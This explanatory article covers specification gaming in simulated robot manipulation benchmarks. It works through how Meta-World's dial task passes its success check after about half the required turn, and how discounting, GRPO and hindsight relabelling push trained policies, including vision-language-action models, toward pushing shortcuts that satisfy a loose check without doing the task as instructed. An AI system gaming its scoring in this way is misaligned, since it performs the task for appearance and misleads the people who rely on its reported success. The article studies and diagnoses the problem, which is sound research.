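# Specification gaming in simulated robot manipulation benchmarks that score only where the object ends up

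## How simulated manipulation benchmarks score a robot

Robot manipulation is the use of robots to move objects, such as picking up a cup, closing a drawer or pushing a box across a table. Much of the research is done in simulation, where a physics engine (a program that computes how bodies move, touch and slide) replaces the real arm and table. A simulated manipulation benchmark is a fixed set of simulated tasks, each with a rule that labels every attempt a success or a failure. Researchers compare robot-control systems mainly by their percentage of successes.

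In many of these tasks, the scoring rule depends only on where the object is. An object within a few centimetres of its goal counts as a success, whether the robot carried, shoved or knocked it there. The task's designers often had one of these methods in mind, but a system that learns by trial and error gets no information about that preference unless the scoring includes it. The system can settle on another method that scores equally well, which AI researchers call specification gaming.

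### Episodes, policies and returns

An episode is one attempt at a task. The starting arrangement of robot and objects usually varies slightly between episodes, and each episode runs in short time steps up to a maximum number, called the horizon. The state is the full description of the simulated world at a given step, including each object's position and orientation and the arm's joint angles. At every step the robot takes an action and the physics engine computes the next state. The policy is the learned rule that chooses each action based on what the robot observes.

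In Meta-World, a benchmark from 2019, policies receive 39 numbers per step, which cover the position and opening of the gripper, the objects in play, the same measurements from the previous step, and the goal. They output four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to set the force of its fingers. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) ran episodes of 500 steps. Many newer policies work from camera images and a written instruction instead. Large models of this kind are usually called vision-language-action models.

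Training also needs a reward, a number that the simulator gives out at each step or at the end of the episode. The return is the total over the episode. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed over the steps t = 0 to T

Here π is the policy, rₜ the reward at step t, T the horizon, and E the average over many episodes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. At 0.99, the value in Yu and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so a policy's discounted total is higher if it gets the object to the goal early.

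Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase its return. The policy tries actions, the simulator gives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a high return become more likely. A dense reward makes this easier because it rises at every step as the robot makes progress. An outcome reward is 1 or 0 for the whole episode, so it provides no learning signal until an attempt succeeds. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on five two-armed tasks, where a model given no demonstrations of the task scored 0% both before and after reinforcement learning.

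The other common method is imitation. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, people or scripts record successful episodes, and training brings the policy's action at each moment closer to the one the demonstrator took. This uses no reward. If the demonstrators grasped the object, the policy learns to grasp it because they did. Many current systems use imitation first and then reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues gave a model one demonstration per task on the LIBERO benchmark and got a success rate of 48.9%. Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward then raised it to 96.9%.

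### Meta-World, LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0

Meta-World has 50 tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm at a table. Yu and colleagues built it to test whether a single policy can learn many skills, or learn a new one quickly after training on others. Researchers still use it for both purposes and for single-task reinforcement learning. McLean and colleagues re-released it in 2025 after undocumented changes had made published scores hard to compare.

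LIBERO has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by human operators. Liu, Zhu and colleagues designed it in *LIBERO* (2023) to study lifelong learning, in which a robot has to learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has since become a default test for vision-language-action models. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods of judging robot behaviour, and most of the reinforcement learning results it covered came from LIBERO. Scores are now close to the maximum. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), the vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 381 of 400 episodes. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) used ten of the longer tasks to test general-purpose AI models as robot controllers.

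RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 two-arm tasks, 731 objects and more than 100,000 demonstrations generated by scripts. In *RoboTwin 2.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a policy on 50 demonstrations per task, then test it for 100 episodes in a tidy scene and 100 in a cluttered one with changed lighting and table height. The best vision-language-action model in their first results, π0, averaged 46.4% success in the tidy scenes and 16.3% in the cluttered ones. Developers now use the suite to train and compare such models. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available policies on it and measured success rates from 46.2% for π0.5 to 93.9% for LingBot-VLA 2.0.

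### Description, reward and success check

A benchmark task has a description, a reward and a success check, which are easy to confuse. The description states in words what the robot should do. The reward is the number that training maximises. The success check is the rule in the simulator's code that labels an episode a success or a failure. Each is defined separately, so they may not agree. Three Meta-World tasks show how much they can differ. The wording of their descriptions comes from the Farama Foundation's *Task Descriptions*, the benchmark's current documentation.

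| Task | Description | What raises the reward | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick-place | "Pick and place a puck to a goal" | closing the gripper on the puck, lifting it, bringing it near the goal | puck within 7 cm of the goal |
| push | "Push the puck to a goal" | closing the gripper on the puck, bringing it near the goal | puck within 5 cm of the goal |
| stick-push | "Grasp a stick and push a box using the stick" | grasping and lifting the stick, moving stick and box towards the goal | object within 12 cm of the goal, and grasped |

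The pick-place task's description and reward both include picking up the puck, but its success check does not. Even the reward stops depending on the grasp once the puck is within 5 cm of the goal, when it jumps to its maximum of 10 whatever the gripper is doing. The push task is described as a push, yet a good part of its reward is available only while the robot is grasping the puck. Stick-push and stick-pull are unusual in that their success checks require a grasp.

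Yu and colleagues defined a separate success check because the size of a reward doesn't reliably indicate whether the robot did the task. For example, their benchmark, Meta-World, has had two generations of dense reward for the same 50 tasks, and the reward for a solved pick-place step was around 1,200 in the older one and is 10 in the newer. When McLean and colleagues trained the PaCo algorithm on ten tasks, its success rate was 26.2% with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer. A success rate therefore depends on the training reward as well as the learning algorithm.

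The reward and the success check can also be the same thing. Liu and colleagues define LIBERO's tasks this way, with a true-or-false test on the state in place of a reward function, although they trained their own policies by imitation. Li and colleagues trained on the simulator's success check alone, giving every action in a successful episode a reward of 1 and every action in a failed one a reward of 0. They chose this method because it works in any environment that has a success check, and nobody has to design a reward for each task by hand. But any gap between the task description and the check is then also a gap between the description and what the policy is trained to do.

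### The distance check and why designers chose it

Yu and colleagues give the typical success check in one line:

success if ‖o − g‖ < ε, otherwise failure

Here o is the object's position, g is the goal's position, and the bars denote the straight-line distance between them. The tolerance ε is "a small distance threshold such as 5 cm"; in Meta-World it ranges from 2 cm for pressing some buttons to 12 cm for the stick tasks. A few tasks use other measures. For example, the lever must come within 7.5 degrees of its target angle, and the nail in the hammer task must travel more than 9 cm into the block. The plain distance check does not measure the object's orientation, its contact with the gripper or the path it took. This matters most when the task description is about something other than position, such as rotating a dial by 180 degrees.

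The other two suites use more detailed conditions, but they also check only the state at one moment, not how the robot brought it about. A LIBERO goal is a list of relations that must all hold, such as On(A, B), In(A, B) or Open(X). RoboTwin 2.0 has a custom rule for each task. Song and colleagues report that the rule for placing an object on a stand requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received the command to open.

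LIBERO checks for success after every control step and ends the episode at the first step that passes. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests AI agents as robot controllers on LIBERO and RoboCasa365 tasks, likewise counts a success at any step, even if the scene changes afterwards. Under this protocol, "where the object ends up" means the first acceptable position it reaches, so an object that slides through the goal region could qualify without stopping there.

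Designers had good reasons to score only the object's final position. A physics engine provides the exact positions of all objects, whereas a real robot has to estimate them from camera images. Wan and colleagues add that such a test takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same state. Human judges are closer to the intent of the task, but they are slow and can disagree. Trials on physical robots are expensive and hard for a second laboratory to reproduce. A fast check is especially useful in reinforcement learning, because every practice attempt must be scored, and Li and colleagues sampled eight attempts from each starting situation. The distance check also favors no particular method, which helps when comparing policies that come from different laboratories and move in different ways.

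Because success checks are so easy to run, they are soon used for more than scoring. MimicGen, a system that generates many demonstrations from a handful of human ones by adapting them to new object positions, keeps only the adapted trials that pass the task's success check. The same few lines of code can thus select the training data, supply the reward and produce the published score, so a mistake in them affects all three. Even so, according to Wan and colleagues, benchmarks report the check's error rate far less often than the success rate it produces. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a later survey, rates the cost of such checks "very low" and lists bugs, lenient thresholds and mismatch with the instruction among their faults.

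### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, gives the standard definition of the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a Lego brick but flipped it over instead. In a manipulation benchmark, the literal specification is the reward or the success check, and the intention is what the description says or what the designers took for granted. A shortcut is a way of passing the check that skips the intended behaviour.

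A shortcut, such as pushing a puck that should have been lifted, is easy to confuse with three other problems. The first is a simulator bug, a fault in the physics such as a contact force that no real object would produce. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting bugs as one class of specification gaming, but a robot can push the puck without a bug. The second is reward tampering, which means interfering with the reward signal itself, for example by overwriting the stored value. A robot that takes a shortcut leaves the scoring code alone and meets its criteria. The third is ordinary failure, where the object ends up short of the goal and the attempt is labelled a failure. This lowers the success rate, whereas a shortcut raises it.

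A false success is an episode that passes the check even though the robot did not do the task as instructed. Song and colleagues call this a "phantom success". A policy can produce false successes without being trained on the check. For example, a policy that learned only from demonstrations can stop halfway through a task in a state that the check happens to accept. The scoring error is the same either way, but only reinforcement learning on the reward or the check trains a policy to repeat the behavior that caused it.

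## The dial-turning task in Meta-World, worked through

The Farama Foundation describes Meta-World's dial task as "Rotate a dial 180 degrees". *CoRe* (2026), which uses the task to test a way of learning rewards from images, adds that the turn is counterclockwise. The scoring code measures a distance instead of the angle turned. It tracks a marker, a point on the dial that moves in a circle as the dial turns, and counts a success when the marker comes within 7 cm of a target point.

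The simulated arm can't twist a dial the way a person does. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), which trains policies on Meta-World tasks, describes the arm as moving in steps of up to 1 cm with the hand's orientation fixed. The robot can instead grip the dial and move its fingers in an arc, or push the dial from one side.

The task description doesn't say whether the robot should grasp the dial or push it. Only four of the 50 descriptions tell the robot to "grasp" something: a stick (twice), the cover of a box, and a puck in a bin. Pushing the dial is therefore a shortcut only if the designers intended the robot to grasp it. Stopping well short of 180 degrees is a clearer failure because the description specifies that angle.

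### The tolerance function

Yu and colleagues give the reward formulas in Appendix E of the Meta-World paper, and they build the dial's from two functions. The first, the tolerance function L, turns a measurement such as a distance into a score between 0 and 1:

L(x) = 1 if x lies between the lower and upper bounds

L(x) = S(d) otherwise, where d = (distance from x to the nearer bound) / margin

The bounds define which values are good enough, and the margin sets how quickly the score drops outside them. S is a long-tailed sigmoid, a curve that falls from 1 towards 0 but flattens out early, so it stays noticeably above 0 far from the bounds.

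The paper's printed formula for S seems to contain a misprint. One full margin outside the bounds, at d = 1, it gives −0.9, although L should never be negative. The function comes from dm_control, a DeepMind library of simulated control tasks. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, a modified copy in another manipulation suite, documents the intended value: the score at the margin is a setting between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.1. The printed result is exactly 1 too low, so a stray "−1" is the likely slip. Without it, the curve is

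S(d) = 1 / (1 + 9d²)

where the 9 is 1/0.1 − 1. The score is 0.31 at half a margin outside the bounds, 0.1 at one margin and 0.027 at two. A Gaussian curve, the default in ManiSkill, also passes through 0.1 at the margin but has dropped to 0.0001 by two. A policy in early training spends much of its time far from the goal, where a Gaussian reward is so flat that one clumsy movement scores about the same as another. The long tail leaves a slope there to learn from.

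### The Hamacher product

The second function combines two scores, a and b, into one:

H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab)

This is the Hamacher product, which works as a soft version of "and". If a is 1, the result is b. If either score is 0 and the other isn't, the result is 0. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.33, where ordinary multiplication would give 0.25. The relative difference is larger for low scores: two scores of 0.1 give 0.053 instead of 0.01, so a robot that is doing badly on both scores still gets a usable reward.

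Taking reciprocals makes the formula easier to handle, because 1/H(a, b) = 1/a + 1/b − 1. For three scores, the reciprocal of the combined score is 1/a + 1/b + 1/c − 2. The scores can be combined in any order, and a score of 1 does not change the result.

McLean and colleagues describe the approach as fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. Each reward combines a set of geometric conditions, each scored up to 1. It uses the Hamacher product where all the conditions must hold and a weighted sum where any one is enough. The designers then multiplied the result by 10, which appeared to help PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) learn.

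### The dial's three factors

At each step, the dial reward is

R = 10 · H(M, H(A, C))

M is the marker factor, which rises to 1 as the marker approaches the target. A is the hand factor, which rises to 1 as the hand approaches a point at a fixed offset from the dial. C is the gripper factor, which rises from 0 to 1 as the gripper closes. The table gives the reward in some possible situations, calculated from the formula using illustrative factor values.

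| Situation | M | A | C | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fingers hold the dial at the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Closed, empty hand has pushed the dial to the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Same push, but the hand has drifted away from the offset point | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Fingers hold the dial, which is still far from the target | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dial and hand are both partly in place | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 |
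| Open hand has pushed the dial to the target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the same because no factor measures whether the hand is holding the dial. A hold would show up as contact between the dial and both fingers, or as fingers that the dial keeps from closing fully, and the reward includes neither measurement. Neither possible meaning of C favors a hold. If C is the command to close the fingers, the holding hand and the empty hand both score 1. If C is how far the fingers have closed, the empty hand scores slightly higher because nothing stops its fingers from meeting.

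The hand factor does restrict the robot somewhat. A hand wrapped around the dial and a hand pressing on its side can't occupy exactly the same place, so the offset may slightly favour one of them, but only through the hand's position. The reward also depends only on the present step, so a robot could knock the dial round with any part of the arm, bring its closed hand to the offset point afterwards, and collect 10 points for every remaining step, provided the dial stayed put and the hand could reach that point.

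In the last row, an open hand pushes the dial to its target and earns no reward, yet the episode counts as a success because the success check tests only the marker's distance from the target. A policy trained on the dense reward would learn to close its fingers, but training on the success check alone, as Li and colleagues did on LIBERO, would not reward it for doing so.

These examples are derived from the formula, not from recordings of a trained policy, and show which behaviours it rewards alike. There is some reason to think the designers expected the robot to push the dial. For tasks that don't need the gripper, Farama Foundation's *Action Space* allows users to set the gripper's part of the action to a constant that keeps the fingers closed. That setting gives the dial's gripper factor its full value throughout. If the designers intended the dial to be pushed with a closed gripper,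 it is harmless that the formula doesn't require a grip.

Replacing the hand-written reward with a learned one wouldn't necessarily make the reward depend on how the robot grips the dial. *CoRe* learns part of its reward from rendered images, using feedback from a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text). It makes the robot arm transparent to reduce that model's errors, so the images show how far the dial has turned but not the robot's fingers.

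### How much turning 7 cm requires

Suppose the marker moves in a circle of radius r around the dial's centre, and the target lies on the same circle, directly opposite the marker's starting point. With an angle φ still to turn, the straight-line distance between marker and target is a chord of the circle:

distance = 2r · sin(φ/2)

With a radius of 5 cm, the marker starts 10 cm from the target. If φ is the angle left to turn, the check passes once 10 · sin(φ/2) is at most 7 cm, at φ ≈ 89 degrees. The robot has then turned the dial by about 91 degrees, roughly half of what the instruction requires.

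The next table shows the reward during the same turn, assuming that the hand and gripper factors are both 1. It also assumes that the marker factor reaches its full value at 7 cm, the same threshold as the success check, and that the margin (the gap between the starting distance and the tolerance) is 3 cm. This geometry is illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Dial turned by | Marker to target | Reward per step | Success check |
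| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 10.0 cm | 1.0 | fails |
| 30° | 9.7 cm | 1.2 | fails |
| 60° | 8.7 cm | 2.7 | fails |
| 75° | 7.9 cm | 5.3 | fails |
| 92° | 6.9 cm | 10 | passes |
| 135° | 3.8 cm | 10 | passes |
| 180° | 0 cm | 10 | passes |

The reward increases tenfold over the first half of the turn and not at all over the second. A policy that has brought the dial to 92 degrees gains nothing by turning it further, and it loses reward whenever the hand moves away from the offset point.

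The angle left unturned when the check passes depends on the geometry, but it stays large even if the geometry changes considerably. It would be 122 degrees for a marker radius of 4 cm, 71 degrees for 6 cm and 41 degrees for 10 cm. At 3.5 cm or less, the check would pass before the robot touched the dial. A large shortfall doesn't require the target to lie on the marker's circle either. If the radius is 5 cm but the target is 3 cm beyond the dial's centre and 3 cm above the plane of the marker, the check passes after a turn of only 78 degrees.

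This affects how the robot can do the task. A straight sideways push turns the dial easily at first, but its leverage falls with the cosine of the angle turned and reaches zero at 90 degrees. To complete a half turn, the robot has to curve its hand around the dial or reposition and push again. For a turn of only 78 degrees, one straight push can be enough. Even at 91 degrees, a slight curve or a little momentum would be enough. In either case the marker moves only about 5 cm sideways, which the hand could cover in as few as five of the episode's 500 steps if the arm keeps up with its commands.

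Because the marker stays on a circle, its position determines the dial's angle exactly, so checking the position with a tighter tolerance would have tested the instruction well. At a radius of 5 cm, an allowance of 7.5 degrees corresponds to about 6.5 mm. The actual tolerance is 7 cm, more than ten times that. This may be reasonable for a puck that can slide anywhere on a table, but the marker's circle is only 10 cm wide.

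The early pass can also cut an evaluation short. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* ends an episode at the first success, so its protocol would stop even a policy that was going to finish the turn.

*Implicit Drifting Policy* (2026) reports scores between 81% and 97% for six methods on the dial task. If those scores use Meta-World's own success check, they are the share of episodes in which the marker came within 7 cm of its target, and the average angle turned could be anything from about a quarter turn upwards.

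### Success checks that test an angle or a grasp

Other Meta-World tasks show that the designers could write more specific checks. The table compares the dial with several of them.

| Task | Description | What counts as success | What the check leaves untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dial-turn | "Rotate a dial 180 degrees" | marker within 7 cm of the target | the angle turned, any hold on the dial |
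| lever-pull | "Pull a lever down 90 degrees" | lever within 7.5 degrees of its target angle | how the robot moved the lever |
| hammer | "Hammer a screw on the wall" | nail more than 9 cm into the block | whether the hammer drove it in |
| stick-push | "Grasp a stick and push a box using the stick" | box within 12 cm of the goal, stick grasped | whether the stick moved the box |
| stick-pull | "Grasp a stick and pull a box with the stick" | box's handle within 12 cm of the goal, end of the stick inserted in the handle | whether the gripper holds the stick |

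The lever task is the closest comparison, since it also requires turning something through a stated angle. Its allowance of 7.5 degrees is about 8% of the 90-degree movement, while the dial's allowance of 89 degrees, in the illustrative geometry, is nearly half of the turn the task calls for. The physics engine computes both joint angles, so checking the dial's angle would have been as easy as checking the lever's. The lever check still doesn't restrict the method, so a robot could pass by hooking or hitting the lever, as long as the lever reached the right angle.

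*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* lists three conditions for Meta-World's built-in grasp test in the stick-push task: the gripper touches the stick, the gap between the fingers is greater than zero, and the stick is higher than when the episode began. The second condition rules out an empty fist, because the fingers must have stopped before meeting. The dial reward has no such condition, so an empty fist earns the full gripper factor.

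Adapting this test for the dial would mean dropping the height condition, because the dial can't be lifted. A robot might then meet the two remaining conditions, contact and a gap between the fingers, by resting slightly open fingers against the dial's side. A stronger test could require contact on the inside of both fingers.

The grasp test in the stick-push check requires the robot to be holding the stick when the box is near its goal, but the check doesn't record what happened to the box before then. In principle, a robot could shove the box into place with its hand, then pick up the stick and pass, so the grasp test alone doesn't establish that the robot used the stick as a tool. It is unclear whether a policy would learn to do this. The task's dense reward encourages grasping the stick and moving it towards the goal, which makes the intended order easier to discover.

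### Why the designers left the method open

Meta-World's first set of rewards, known as V1, was much more prescriptive. Its designers wrote one reward for pick-place-wall, in which the robot carries a puck past a wall, and adapted it to the other tasks. In the sequence McLean and colleagues describe, the robot moves its open gripper above the object, lowers it and closes it. It then rises high enough to clear any wall, moves above the goal and descends. The reward also recorded that the gripper had closed, so that it would stay closed during the later steps.

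When a task didn't need the whole sequence, the designers removed the unnecessary steps. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others, maximising the reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. If a reward specifies a method that doesn't fit the task, the robot can learn to follow that method closely and still fail the task.

The designers wrote the second set of rewards, V2, mostly from scratch for each task, with four aims. PPO should be able to learn each task to a high success rate within 20 million steps. The rewards should be "minimally opinionated", meaning that the robot shouldn't make movements, such as rising to avoid obstacles, that obviously result from the reward and not from the success criterion. They should be similar in scale across tasks. And they should be Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the present state, not on earlier states or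 hidden variables.

Under the second aim, the success check largely determines what the reward should require. If the check doesn't require the robot to grip the dial, a reward that did would produce a movement for its own sake, which the designers wanted to avoid. Their reason was sensible, since a robot may find a better route than the one its programmer imagined. But a reward that avoids prescribing such movements can still miss the point of the task if the check is too loose.

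The V2 rewards don't follow that aim strictly. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that they contain a lot of information about "bottleneck" states, which the robot has to pass through, such as having an object in its gripper. This information helps learning, and PPO reached about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The gripper factor in the dial task's reward also favors a particular method, since the success check accepts an open hand, but the method it favors isn't holding the dial.

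Fuzzy logic also explains why the reward is flat for the second half of the turn. A satisfied condition scores exactly 1, so it drops out of the Hamacher product. The designers considered this an advantage, because each condition affects the robot only when it isn't met, and they could add conditions to a task until PPO learned it. But it also means that every position within the bounds gets the same score. If the bounds cover half of the dial's turn, a half-turned dial earns as much reward as a fully turned one.

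The Markovian aim rules out path conditions, which are requirements on what happens during the episode. A reward computed only from the present state can't check that the robot held the dial throughout the turn. It could still give credit for holding the dial at each step, as the stick-push reward does for the stick, and it could test the dial's present angle. So the aim explains why the reward doesn't check the history of the turn, but the lack of a grasp test and the large error accepted in the angle were choices about this particular task.

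Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* explains that users can still select either set. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that V2's more even scale also prevents the robot from identifying its task by the size of the reward. It adds that MTBench, a later benchmark, multiplied the dense reward by 0.01 to make training on many tasks easier. In the dial task, applying this to the whole reward would reduce 10 points to 0.1 for both the robot that grips and the robot that pushes, so they would still be tied.

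## Why training settles on the shortcut

A robot that grips the dial and a robot that pushes it earn the same reward, so other parts of the training process determine which method the policy learns. A discounted return is higher if the object arrives early, and an outcome reward favours whichever method works more often. The policy also learns only from movements the robot tries, and some algorithms relabel failed attempts as successes. On a flat table, these factors tend to favour pushing an object over picking it up.

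### Many routes to one end state

An episode in Meta-World consists of 500 actions of four numbers each, so it takes 2,000 numbers to describe what the policy did. The distance check uses three, the coordinates of the object. Write τ for the whole episode and o(τ) for the place where the object ends up. A score that depends only on the end state has the form

R(τ) = h(o(τ))

where h is any function of position. If a push and a carry leave the object in the same place, o(τ) is the same for both, and so is R, whatever h is. The designers can tighten the tolerance or replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, and the two episodes will still tie, because these changes affect only h. A tighter tolerance helps only when the end states differ, as with a half-turned and a fully turned dial.

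Sometimes pushing and grasping are rewarded equally on purpose. Yu and colleagues describe opening a door or a drawer as "pushing or grasping" the object, so either method is fine for those tasks. Li and colleagues, who trained vision-language-action models by rewarding only success, note that "grasping and pushing yield equivalent rewards" when they succeed. They consider this an advantage because it leaves the policy free to find new solutions, and their policy did learn to push objects that were grasped in every demonstration.

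### Arriving early pays more

Suppose a policy can push a puck to its goal by step 40, or grasp it and carry it there by step 70, because a grasp takes extra steps to lower the hand, close the fingers and lift. Suppose also that the reward is 0 before the puck arrives and 10 at every step afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps, arriving at step k gives a return of

10 · (0.99ᵏ + 0.99ᵏ⁺¹ + … + 0.99⁴⁹⁹) = 1000 · (0.99ᵏ − 0.99⁵⁰⁰)

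The discounted return is about 662 for the push and 488 for the grasp. The push's return is 36% higher, although each episode counts as one success. Without discounting, the returns would be 4,600 and 4,300, a difference of only 7%. Most of the preference for speed therefore comes from the discount factor, which researchers usually choose to help the algorithm learn, not because the task is urgent.

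A dense reward could offset this by giving points for the grasp itself. If the robot holds the puck from step 30 until it arrives at step 70, each point per step for holding adds about 24.5 to the return. Closing the gap of 174 would take about 7.1 points per step even if the push earned nothing on the way, which is a lot compared with the 10 points for a solved task.

Rewards that only penalise delay have the same effect. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) uses a reward of −1 for every step at which the object is away from its goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.98. With this reward, the push in the example would have a return of −27.7 and the grasp −37.8.

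Li and colleagues' outcome reward is 1 for any success, fast or slow, so this calculation doesn't apply to it. Time still matters in two ways. Each episode has a step limit (200, 400 or 800 on RoboTwin 2.0, depending on the task), and a robot that fumbles a grasp and tries again may run out of steps and fail. Their training objective also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so when the robot chooses between pushing and grasping, a choice that led to a 100-step success gets twice the weight of one that led to a 200-step success.

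### The more reliable method wins

Li and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts from the same starting situation. It gives each attempt an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes that attempt's actions more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative):

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows that when rewards are 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on p, the share of attempts that succeed. Every success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and every failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

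If the robot pushes in two of eight attempts and succeeds both times, and grasps in the other six and succeeds once, three of the eight succeed and p is 0.375. Each success gets +1.29 and each failure −0.77. The successful grasp gets as much credit as either push, but the five failed grasps bring the average for grasping down to (1.29 − 5 × 0.77)/6, or about −0.43, while pushing averages +1.29. This group therefore makes pushing more likely and grasping, on balance, less likely, even though the algorithm has no term for whether the robot pushes or grasps.

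The next table applies the same formula to other groups.

| Pushes that succeed | Grasps that succeed | Average advantage, pushing | Average advantage, grasping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 2 | 1 of 6 | +1.29 | −0.43 |
| 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1 of 2 | 6 of 6 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |

The second row could come from later in the same training run, when the policy mostly pushes. A failed grasp is now penalized by 1.73 instead of 0.77, because failures stand out more in a group that mostly succeeds. The robot also grasps less often, so it has fewer chances to improve. An early difference in reliability can therefore become permanent, even if grasping would have been just as reliable after more practice.

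Selection alone can produce a large shift. In the first row, the policy pushes in 25% of its attempts, but pushes make up two of the three successes. Keeping only the successful attempts would raise the policy's rate of pushing from 25% to 67%.

Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, such as the one trained on demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that repeated GRPO updates with this penalty and a 1-or-0 reward lead to a higher probability of success than the reference policy had. The proof doesn't establish which kind of success becomes more common. In the ideal case, a policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability of every successful episode by the same factor. Pushes would then still outnumber grasps 2 to 1 at the end of training,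 making up about 67% of successes, as they did under the reference policy.

Li and colleagues removed the penalty, both to save memory and time and because it might limit the exploration of new behaviours. Without it, nothing in the objective keeps the policy grasping the object as the demonstrators did, so pushing can replace grasping entirely.

### Random movement finds pushes first

A method has to succeed at least once before an outcome reward can reinforce it. Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, measured how rarely this happens with grasping. They ran 400,000 random arm movements in each of ten simulated scenes, which paired two robot hands with five household objects. A two-fingered gripper that started far from the object touched it in 9% to 19% of attempts, and a four-fingered hand that started closer touched it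 in 31% to 54%. The highest grasp success rate in any scene was about 0.06%.

In that best scene, where the four-fingered hand reached for a crisps can, the robot touched the can about 770 times for every grasp. This is not the ratio of successful pushes to successful grasps, because a touch doesn't necessarily push the object to the goal. But every touch that moves the object gives the algorithm some information about pushing, while most give it little about lifting. The researchers had also built in a reflex that closed the hand at first contact, so a policy that had to learn when to close its fingers would presumably grasp less often. A bump can also make the grasp harder. The four-fingered hand touched a cracker box more often than any other object but was about ten times less likely to grasp it, which Huber and colleagues attribute to the box falling over into a position where the hand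 could no longer pick it up.

Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, found a similar difference between Meta-World tasks. They trained policies without demonstrations or hand-written dense rewards. In the push and sweep-into tasks, random behaviour sometimes succeeded, and the robot could get the object to its goal in several ways, such as "pushing or stabbing", while in pick-place it had to grasp the object and carry it. An existing method, contrastive reinforcement learning, succeeded 70% of the time on push and 81% on sweep-into, but only 27% on pick-place. Their own method, which concentrates training on moments around contact, raised pick-place to 57% and changed the other two much less. The tasks also differ in ways other than the need for a grasp, but the size of the improvement suggests that the rarity of contact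 was a large part of the difficulty.

Policies that start from demonstrations explore differently, since they already reach for the object and try to grasp it. They may still discover pushing by accident, because the hand can shove the object along if the fingers miss and the arm carries on towards the goal. Li and colleagues also changed several settings to make their policies try more unusual actions. They raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of action is, from 1.0 to 1.6. With two options, one picked 1% of the time at temperature 1.0 is picked about 5% of the time at 1.6. They also let the probability of an action rise by up to 28% in one update instead of 20%. These two changes improved success rates on LIBERO's longer tasks by roughly 15 and 10 percentage points respectively. But neither change specifically favours better grasps, so they also make an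 accidental push easier to find.

Exploration also explains why some policies learn nothing, not even a shortcut. After training on 100 demonstrations of picking up two bottles, Li and colleagues' model succeeded 1.2% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this only to 4.3%. At 1.2%, about 91% of groups of eight contain no success, so every advantage in them is zero. With 1,000 demonstrations, the model started at 29.7%, where only about 6% of groups contain no success, and reinforcement learning raised this to 68.3%.

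### Hindsight relabelling

Andrychowicz and colleagues developed hindsight experience replay for tasks where success is too rare to learn from. Suppose the goal is on the right of the table and the robot knocks a box to the left. An ordinary algorithm records a failure. Hindsight relabelling also stores a copy of the episode in which the goal is the place where the box stopped. In this copy the robot succeeded, so the policy learns how to move the box there. Since the policy takes the goal as an input, it can learn from many such episodes to move the box wherever the user asks.

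The procedure has four steps:

1. Run an episode with the original goal g and store each step with its reward.
2. Choose a new goal g′ from the positions the object actually reached, such as its final position.
3. Recompute the reward at each step as if g′ had been the goal all along.
4. Store the relabelled steps next to the originals and train on both.

The method needs a rule that maps each state to a goal the state satisfies. Andrychowicz and colleagues used m(s) = s_object, the position of the object, which leaves out the gripper and fingers. Like the distance check, this rule maps many states to the same position, but relabelling applies it to every episode, including the failures. Carrying a box 10 cm and knocking it 10 cm become equally good examples of moving a box 10 cm. Because early exploration produces far more knocks than grasps, most relabelled successes in which the box moved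 will be knocks.

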